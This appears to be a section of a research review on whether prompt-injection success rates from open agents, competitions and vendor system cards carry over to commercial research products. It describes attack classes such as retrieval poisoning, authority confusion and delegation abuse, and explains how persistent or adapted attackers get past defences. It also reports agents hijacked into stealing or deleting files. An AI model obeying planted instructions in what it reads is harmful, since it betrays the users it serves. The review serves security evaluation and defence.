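Commercial research products often use reasoning models, but the evidence on whether reasoning helps resist attacks is mixed. Reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attack success rate from 1.61% to 1.47%, but o3-mini's rate was slightly higher with more reasoning (4.75% against 4.23%). Kimi K2 resisted the rerun attacks a little better with reasoning on. Most of the other models in the late 2025 competition ran with reasoning off, so their rates may not match those of products that use it.

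### What happens when attackers keep trying

A low success rate gives limited protection if the attacker can try again. If every try had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose one planted page in 100 always fools the model and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1%. Reposting a page that failed will never work, but writing 100 different pages gives about a 63% chance that at least one works. Attackers can also improve later attempts by learning from failures, and a vendor that notices the attempts can block them.

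In February 2026, VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach about that rate. It took far more presumably because some scenarios were easy to attack, while almost no attack worked in others.

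After 200 attempts, the attack success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These rates match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test had 14 scenarios, the safeguards protected the model in only three more of them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The setting mattered more than the safeguards, since the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards.

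CAISI found a similar pattern with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It repeated attacks with five different goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files, 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion times, and the second rate would be almost 100%. The attacker's goal therefore had a large effect on the result, which the average over all five doesn't show.

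Each time a research product retrieves a planted page for a report, the attack has another chance to succeed. If the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, a page retrieved for 10,000 reports would affect about ten of them on average. A page that fools the product for one user is more likely to fool it for others who ask similar questions. This does not change the average, but it makes the number of affected reports vary more around it.

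### The latest vendor figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in September, report results from nearly the same outside test. Gray Swan selected about 1,800 successful attacks from its competitions in the first half of 2026 and ran them on newer models. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

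| Model | Safeguards during the test | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General filters on, injection defences off | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General filters on, injection defences off | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | On | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unknown | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | 27.0% |

A single attack attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.4% of the time against Claude Opus 5. The figure for Google's model comes from Anthropic's card, not Google's. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested competitors' models through their public developer interfaces, which may have included extra safeguards. Differences in safeguards probably don't explain Anthropic's lead, because its protections designed specifically for injections were off.

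No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 when it called tools and read the text they returned, which is the setting closest to a research agent. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time on coding tasks and 4.1% of the time on a graphical interface. In the late 2025 competition, tool-calling agents were the easiest to attack overall, with 4.8% of attempts succeeding, compared with 3.1% for graphical interfaces and 2.5% for coding. A finding about which kind of agent is weakest can therefore become outdated within a year.

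Anthropic's test was also closer than the competition to the product its customers use. When a general filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5.1. This happened in 23% of runs, so customers who choose Fable 5.1 may sometimes get a different model. The switch made little difference to security in this test, since attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs with Opus 4.8 and 4 of 5,471 with Fable 5.1.

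### How much to trust vendors' tests

OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. The model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but at OpenAI's internal failure rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time.

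One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its models as well as to test them. Its internal test may therefore mostly use the kinds of attack the model has been trained to resist. That test is useful for checking whether the training worked, but the outside result is a better guide to what an attacker the model hasn't trained against could do.

The outside test has its own bias, probably in favour of new models. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on earlier models, and nobody had adapted them to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the resulting test because some of the attacks were made for them, so it reports only models that were not targeted. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how well any of those models would resist attacks designed for it. In CAISI's experiment, designing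 attacks for the model raised their success rate from 11% to 81%.

Gray Swan is also not fully independent of the vendors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-sponsored the spring 2025 competition. Anthropic proposed the late 2025 one, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on it. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Gray Swan's Mateusz Dziemian (2026) explains that the labs receive the successful attacks on their own models to train defences, while Gray Swan keeps the rest for future tests. He also promotes the company's security products. Still, the competition paper reports unflattering results for several of the companies involved, and the UK and US institutes received the full data.

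CAISI has nothing to sell, so its work is the most independent of the three. But its detailed hijacking experiment covered only one model, from 2024. CAISI reports that in a later evaluation, DeepSeek's models were easier than leading US models to hijack into actions such as running malware and giving away login details. That comparison is useful to someone choosing a backbone model, but it doesn't give an attack success rate for any research product.

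### How close the tests come to a research product

Most of these tests ran a real commercial model in a simulated environment. CAISI's environment was entirely simulated, as were the tools in the spring 2025 competition. The late 2025 competition was somewhat more realistic for coding because the organisers used real software projects and records of real coding sessions. The tests in the September system cards came closest to deployed conditions because some or all of the vendors' safeguards were on, but the agents still worked on Gray Swan's tasks rather than inside ChatGPT or Gemini.

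A research product differs from all of these in ways that could raise or lower the rates. The injection tests measured how often attacks succeeded once the agent had received the planted text, so a product that seldom retrieves the planted page would have a lower overall rate. A research agent also reads dozens of other pages, and in experiments by Dong and colleagues, more searching made injected instructions much less effective.

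However, the competition averages include all the failed attempts made while developing an attack. A product built on a model with an average attack success rate of 1% could therefore still be highly vulnerable to one well-prepared attack, as OpenAI's research agent was to the ShadowLeak email.

The harms also differ, because the late 2025 scenarios targeted actions unavailable to a research agent that mainly reads and writes reports, such as approving a code change, unlocking a garage or deleting an appointment. The results on data theft are more relevant to a research agent with access to private files. No scenario tested whether a planted source had slanted a long report, so these rates can't substitute for the source-poisoning rates measured on open agents.

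Gray Swan has continued to run injection competitions, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from the AI developer Reflection. The report also describes a three-week public bug bounty for indirect prompt injections against production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in a real product. Reflection, one of the sponsors, calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. The bounty's results should be a better guide to finished products than results from simulated workplaces, but they will cover deep research only if a vendor has entered a research agent.

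## When is an open agent a fair stand-in for a product?

Researchers who attack an open agent defend that choice mainly on practical grounds, and rarely claim that the agent is a copy of ChatGPT or Gemini. Their best reason is that other people can repeat the test. Vendors often update closed models without announcing it (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*), so nobody can be sure that two research groups attacked the same system. An open agent that runs on a saved model and saved web pages stays the same between experiments.

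An open agent also lets researchers change one part at a time. Outsiders can't do this with a product because they usually have only "black-box" access, which means they can send it inputs and see the outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note that a tester with this access can't study a product's filters separately from the rest of the system. The tester also has to guess which of a vast number of inputs might cause a failure, and can easily miss rare failures. In a private copy of an open agent, researchers can inspect every step, and no real user reads the planted page.

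The other argument for stand-ins is that products and open agents have much the same structure. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that surrounding code calls repeatedly, preparing each input and acting on each output. The paper says this description covers both OpenAI's deep research and most open frameworks. A weakness that comes from this shared structure should appear in both kinds of agent. But open agents and products differ most in their surrounding code, which the paper says plays a crucial part in a real agent's security, for example by restricting what the agent may do at each step.

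### The case against

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, use the term "surrogate fallacy" for applying findings from tested models to untested ones. They reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, and judged that 34 committed the fallacy at least in part. They consider it flawed to extrapolate from small open models to large proprietary ones, especially in security, where an attack may depend on details of one model's behaviour.

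Their experiments show how large the differences can be. They gave each model a secret and tried 1,000 times to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the secret 4.6% of the time and a later version 16.1%, while no version of GPT-4o leaked it more than about 1% of the time. Even two downloadable copies of the same open model, CodeLlama 7B, both compressed to 4 bits, leaked it 15% and 58% of the time. Yet 53 of the 72 papers gave too little detail to identify the exact model.

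The framework also affects how secure a model is. *AgentCanary* (2026) ran eight open-weight models in three open frameworks, with the same tasks and the same automated judge. The frameworks' average security scores were almost equal, from 50.4 to 52.3, but individual models' scores varied more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 in OpenClaw and 43.8 in Hermes, while GLM-5 scored 62.3 in OpenClaw and 71.7 in Hermes. Someone choosing a framework based on one model's results could therefore make the wrong choice for another.

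Simulated search is another source of error. Luo and colleagues found that the 34 studies in their survey used collections ranging from a few pages to more than 70,000, and the size of the collection and the ranking method affect how easily a planted page reaches the agent. The studies also used more than ten incompatible measures of success. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found the same problem in work on agents more generally. One measure counts an attack as successful if a malicious record enters an agent's memory, even if the agent never acts on it. Another counts a success if any one of several prompts works.

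Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are also harder to evaluate than attacks on older AI systems. In the standard test of an image classifier, the attacker could change each pixel by only a small, fixed amount, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. An attack on a language model can be any text, and deciding whether the output is harmful takes judgement. Researchers often leave that decision to another language model, which may count a harmless answer as a successful attack, or give a near-perfect score to a defence that works the same way it does. Automated searches still tend to find weaker attacks than people do. Tests of prompt injection also need a realistic environment, which many studies simulate.

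### Replies to the critics

Most of these objections weaken the numbers measured on an open agent more than the explanation of how an attack works. Evertz and colleagues accept broader claims if researchers test a diverse, representative set of models and state the limits. Rando and colleagues see two good reasons to study attacks, to expose real vulnerabilities and to improve scientific understanding, and want researchers to state in each paper which one they are pursuing. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, well-defined problems, even unrealistic ones. They admit this doesn't guarantee progress, since the problem of small image changes that fool models is still unsolved after a decade. They also report the opposing view that researchers were right to move on from such toy problems to real systems.

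Testing the product itself also has limits. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025), which tested six popular coding agents, warns that hidden guard models can make it unclear whether the main model or the system around it stopped an attack. When the test needed a product's secret prompts, the researchers used leaked versions, which may have been incomplete or out of date.

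Still, a test of the product gives direct evidence of how the actual system behaves in practice, which no stand-in can. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit for this reason. Casper and colleagues agree that black-box access is useful but want auditors to see more, including the model's internal activity, the source code and the vendor's own test results. They suggest protecting the vendor's secrets with restricted interfaces, secure research sites and legal agreements. Auditors could then test the real product's parts separately without a stand-in, but only if the vendor agreed or the law required it.

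### Isolating the design: Agent-Fence

In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran eight agent designs on one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to separate the effect of an agent's design from that of its model. Two were research agents, and the others included general frameworks such as AutoGPT and LangGraph. All worked on the same 91 questions, whose correct answers and supporting facts were known in advance. Each agent planned its research, answered with citations and took follow-up questions, while the researchers gradually introduced an attack over the conversation.

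The study, first released in February 2026, covered 14 classes of attack. A run counted as a "security break" if the agent's log showed that it had misused a tool, obeyed someone not authorized to instruct it, let the attack corrupt its memory or goal, or given a wrong answer because of the attack. The table shows the share of runs with a break, averaged over the designs, for the classes with published figures.

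| Attack class | Share of runs with a break | Effect of looser settings |
|---|---|---|
| Running up costs ("denial of wallet") | 62% | From 58% to 81% |
| Confusing the agent about who has authority | 54% | Not reported |
| Poisoning retrieved documents | 47% | Changed by less than 10 points |
| Manipulating the plan | 44% | Changed by less than 10 points |
| Abusing code execution | 22% | From 22% to 49% |
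| Abusing delegation between agents | 18% | From 18% to 46% |
| Direct and indirect prompt injection | Below 20% | Not reported |

Across attack classes, LangGraph had the lowest average break rate (29%) and AutoGPT the highest (51%). The agents all used the same model, so the model can't explain the difference. Designs with wider access to tools, more retries or weaker separation between planning, memory and tools had higher break rates. When the researchers turned off persistent memory in two agents, breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%.

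Testing different agent designs on the same model makes their differences easy to interpret, but not their similarities. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) ran seven code-repair frameworks on GPT-4o-mini and found that they failed in similar ways. The results could not show whether the shared model, the prompts or the tasks caused this.

Testing on one fixed model also can't show whether the designs would rank the same way on another. Puppala and colleagues say they repeated part of the experiment on a second model and the relative differences held, but they don't name the model or give figures. The reversal in *AgentCanary* is a reason for caution. Puppala and colleagues also gave the agents the same tools, search system and budgets wherever possible, which made the experiment cleaner but removed many of the choices that distinguish products. They don't claim to rank implementations.

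The absolute rates need even more care. Only 18% of all breaks were wrong answers caused by an attack, so most breaks did not produce a misleading report. The numbers for direct prompt injection also conflict. The paper marks an attack class as a full exposure for a design if it caused a break in at least 30% of runs, and it marks direct injection that way for all eight designs. The average for that class should therefore be at least 30%, but the paper reports it as below 20%. It is unclear whether direct injection is one of the weakest attacks or the only one that works on every design.

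A high success rate for attacks that run up an open agent's costs may matter little to a product's users, because a vendor can cap the length of a research run and, on a flat subscription, pays for the extra computing. A developer who pays for each request has more to lose. The result for poisoned documents is harder to discount, because the break rate barely changed when the settings did.

Bazinska and colleagues did the opposite experiment, holding the agent's situation fixed and comparing 34 models. They froze an agent at the moment it receives hostile text and tried attacks selected from 194,331 that people had written in an online game. Reasoning made models more secure, while size had no clear relation to security. This isolates the model's effect well, but it doesn't test whether the agent would have retrieved the hostile text.

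### What happened with image recognition

Computer-vision researchers faced the question of stand-ins years earlier. A small change to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, and a picture altered to fool one classifier often fools another. Most research on this used laboratory models as both stand-in and target. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested the conclusions of that research on commercial services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They used their own models to alter pictures, trying 180 combinations of model, training and attack method, and sent the altered pictures to the services.

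The attacks transferred, but not often. On average the services mislabelled between 6% (Alibaba) and 23% (Google) of the altered pictures. Of six laboratory conclusions, one held, two held in part and three failed:

| Laboratory conclusion | Result on commercial services |
|---|---|
| Simple one-step attacks transfer better than elaborate ones | Held |
| Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label almost never transfer | Held in part: they worked less often, but they did work |
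| Allowing a larger change to each pixel helps a lot | Held in part: the overall size of the change mattered more |
| Simpler models make better stand-ins | Failed: a medium-sized model could be best |
| One family of models makes the best stand-ins | Failed: no family was best |
| Attacks that fool the stand-in by a wider margin transfer better | Failed for the usual measure of the margin |

Some of the strongest attacks on the laboratory models were among the worst at fooling the services. Mao and colleagues suggest that these attacks used too much information specific to the stand-in. A poisoning attack that researchers have tuned on one open agent may also rely too much on details specific to that agent.

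They also found that "similar" is hard to define. In the main test, stand-ins that had already learned from a large image collection were more accurate, and so presumably more like the commercial models. These stand-ins were better for making a service give a particular wrong label, but worse when any error counted as success. By analogy, an open agent that closely resembles ChatGPT could be a good stand-in for studying one attack and a poor one for another.

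A fake dishwasher review may carry over to a commercial product more easily than the image attacks on research agents, provided the product's search finds it. The image attacks relied on calculations inside a particular model, whereas anyone can write a fake review without one.

### Errors in both directions

A failure rate measured on an open agent is probably too high for a product that has safeguards the agent lacks. For example, the version of OpenAI's deep research that apparently lacked the added safeguards handled requests for private information much less safely than the version with them. Simulated search can also raise the measured rate if it omits spam filters.

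The attack success rate measured on an open agent is likely to be too low for a product that has private data, memory or permissions the agent lacks. In Agent-Fence, attacks on delegation succeeded more than twice as often under looser settings, which gives a rough idea of the effect of permissions. A test with fixed attacks also tends to understate what a persistent attacker can do, as CAISI found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

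These errors can mask one another. Suppose a planted page fools an open agent 30% of the time, and a product's filters stop nine out of ten such pages, which lowers the rate to 3%. An attacker who writes ten different pages, each with an independent 3% chance, has about a 26% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.97^10). That is close to the original 30% only by coincidence, since the 30% was the chance of a single page fooling the open agent.

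An open agent's attack success rate can still set a useful limit on a product's if the differences between them all raise the rate or all lower it. If a product used the same model and search as the open agent, had no extra data or permissions, and only added filters, the open agent's rate would probably be a ceiling for that attack. Most commercial research products differ from open agents in some ways that raise the rate and others that lower it, so the open agent's rate is neither a ceiling nor a floor. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of work on agent security, makes the broader point that success rates on benchmarks do not map directly to risk in deployment.

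### What evidence each kind of transfer needs

Research on an open agent is most useful for showing that a type of weakness exists and what causes it. Researchers can add or remove a feature and see whether the weakness changes, as the WebThinker jailbreak study did. They then need to check the product's documentation or visible behaviour for the same feature, and ideally find one case where the product fails the same way. One case is enough, since the claim is only that the weakness exists. It is harder to show that a weakness is absent, because testing an open agent without memory can't reveal flaws in a product's memory.

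Researchers have to run an attack on the product itself to learn whether it works there unchanged. They can first try it on several open frameworks and models. An attack that works on all of them is more likely to carry over, because it is less likely to depend on the details of any single one.

An open agent's attack success rate is only a starting point for estimating a product's rate. A proper estimate also requires testing the product, with its usual safeguards on and against an attacker who has had time to adapt, to measure how often it retrieves the planted page and how often its model then accepts the page's claim. A vendor could measure all of this in a private copy of the product, but outsiders can at best estimate parts of it.

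To support a ranking, researchers need to get the same order in several set-ups. Mao and colleagues discourage readers from using their results to compare the four image services, because they tested only a few kinds of picture and matched the services' labels to their own by hand. The order also depended on the attack. Alibaba was good at resisting attacks aimed at any error but not those aimed at a particular label, while Baidu was the opposite. Even a stable ranking of backbone models applies only to the models, so a buyer choosing between finished products needs a test of those products.

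Open agents are good for testing a defence, because researchers can run the same attack with the defence on and off. To predict how much it would help a product, they also need to know what the product already does, how much the defence harms ordinary reports, and whether it still works against an attacker who knows about it. Luo and colleagues designed a defence that labels evidence that the agent found only by following up a concept from a single website. It lowered the success rate of their invented-criterion attack from 20% to 15%. But when the attacker adapted by introducing the criterion on two websites, the defence made almost no difference (18.8% without it and 17.5% with it). Of the 34 studies in their survey, 14 evaluated a defence, but almost none of those used an attack designed to get past it.

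### What researchers should report

Several of these papers recommend details that would make results easier to apply to other systems.

| What to report | Why it helps | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows and can do | A rate for someone who can edit a popular page doesn't apply to someone who can only publish a new one | Luo and colleagues |
| What the agent read and cited, separately from its conclusion | Readers can see where the attack succeeded or failed | Luo and colleagues |
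| The quality of reports without an attack | A defence may work by making the agent less useful | Luo and colleagues |
| How well the agent does its job during the attack | Readers can compare the cost of defences across papers | *A Survey on Agentic Security* |
| Exact model version, route of access and date | Two versions under one name can behave differently | Evertz and colleagues |
| A human check of automated judgements | The judge may be wrong | Evertz and colleagues |
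| The tester's level of access | Some failures are invisible from outside | Casper and colleagues |

Studies differ in what they assume an attacker can do. Of the 34 studies in the survey by Luo and colleagues, 23 assumed an attacker who publishes new pages, three assumed one who can edit existing pages on other people's sites, and two assumed one who can insert entries directly into search results. None considered an attacker who controls the search service itself, although many agents depend on an outside company for search.

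Luo and colleagues want shared test environments to include both frozen copies of web pages and search rankings that researchers can swap. Researchers could then run the same attack under a lenient ranking and a strict one, and report a range of success rates. A range would suit a commercial product better than a single rate, because outsiders don't know how strict the product's ranking is.
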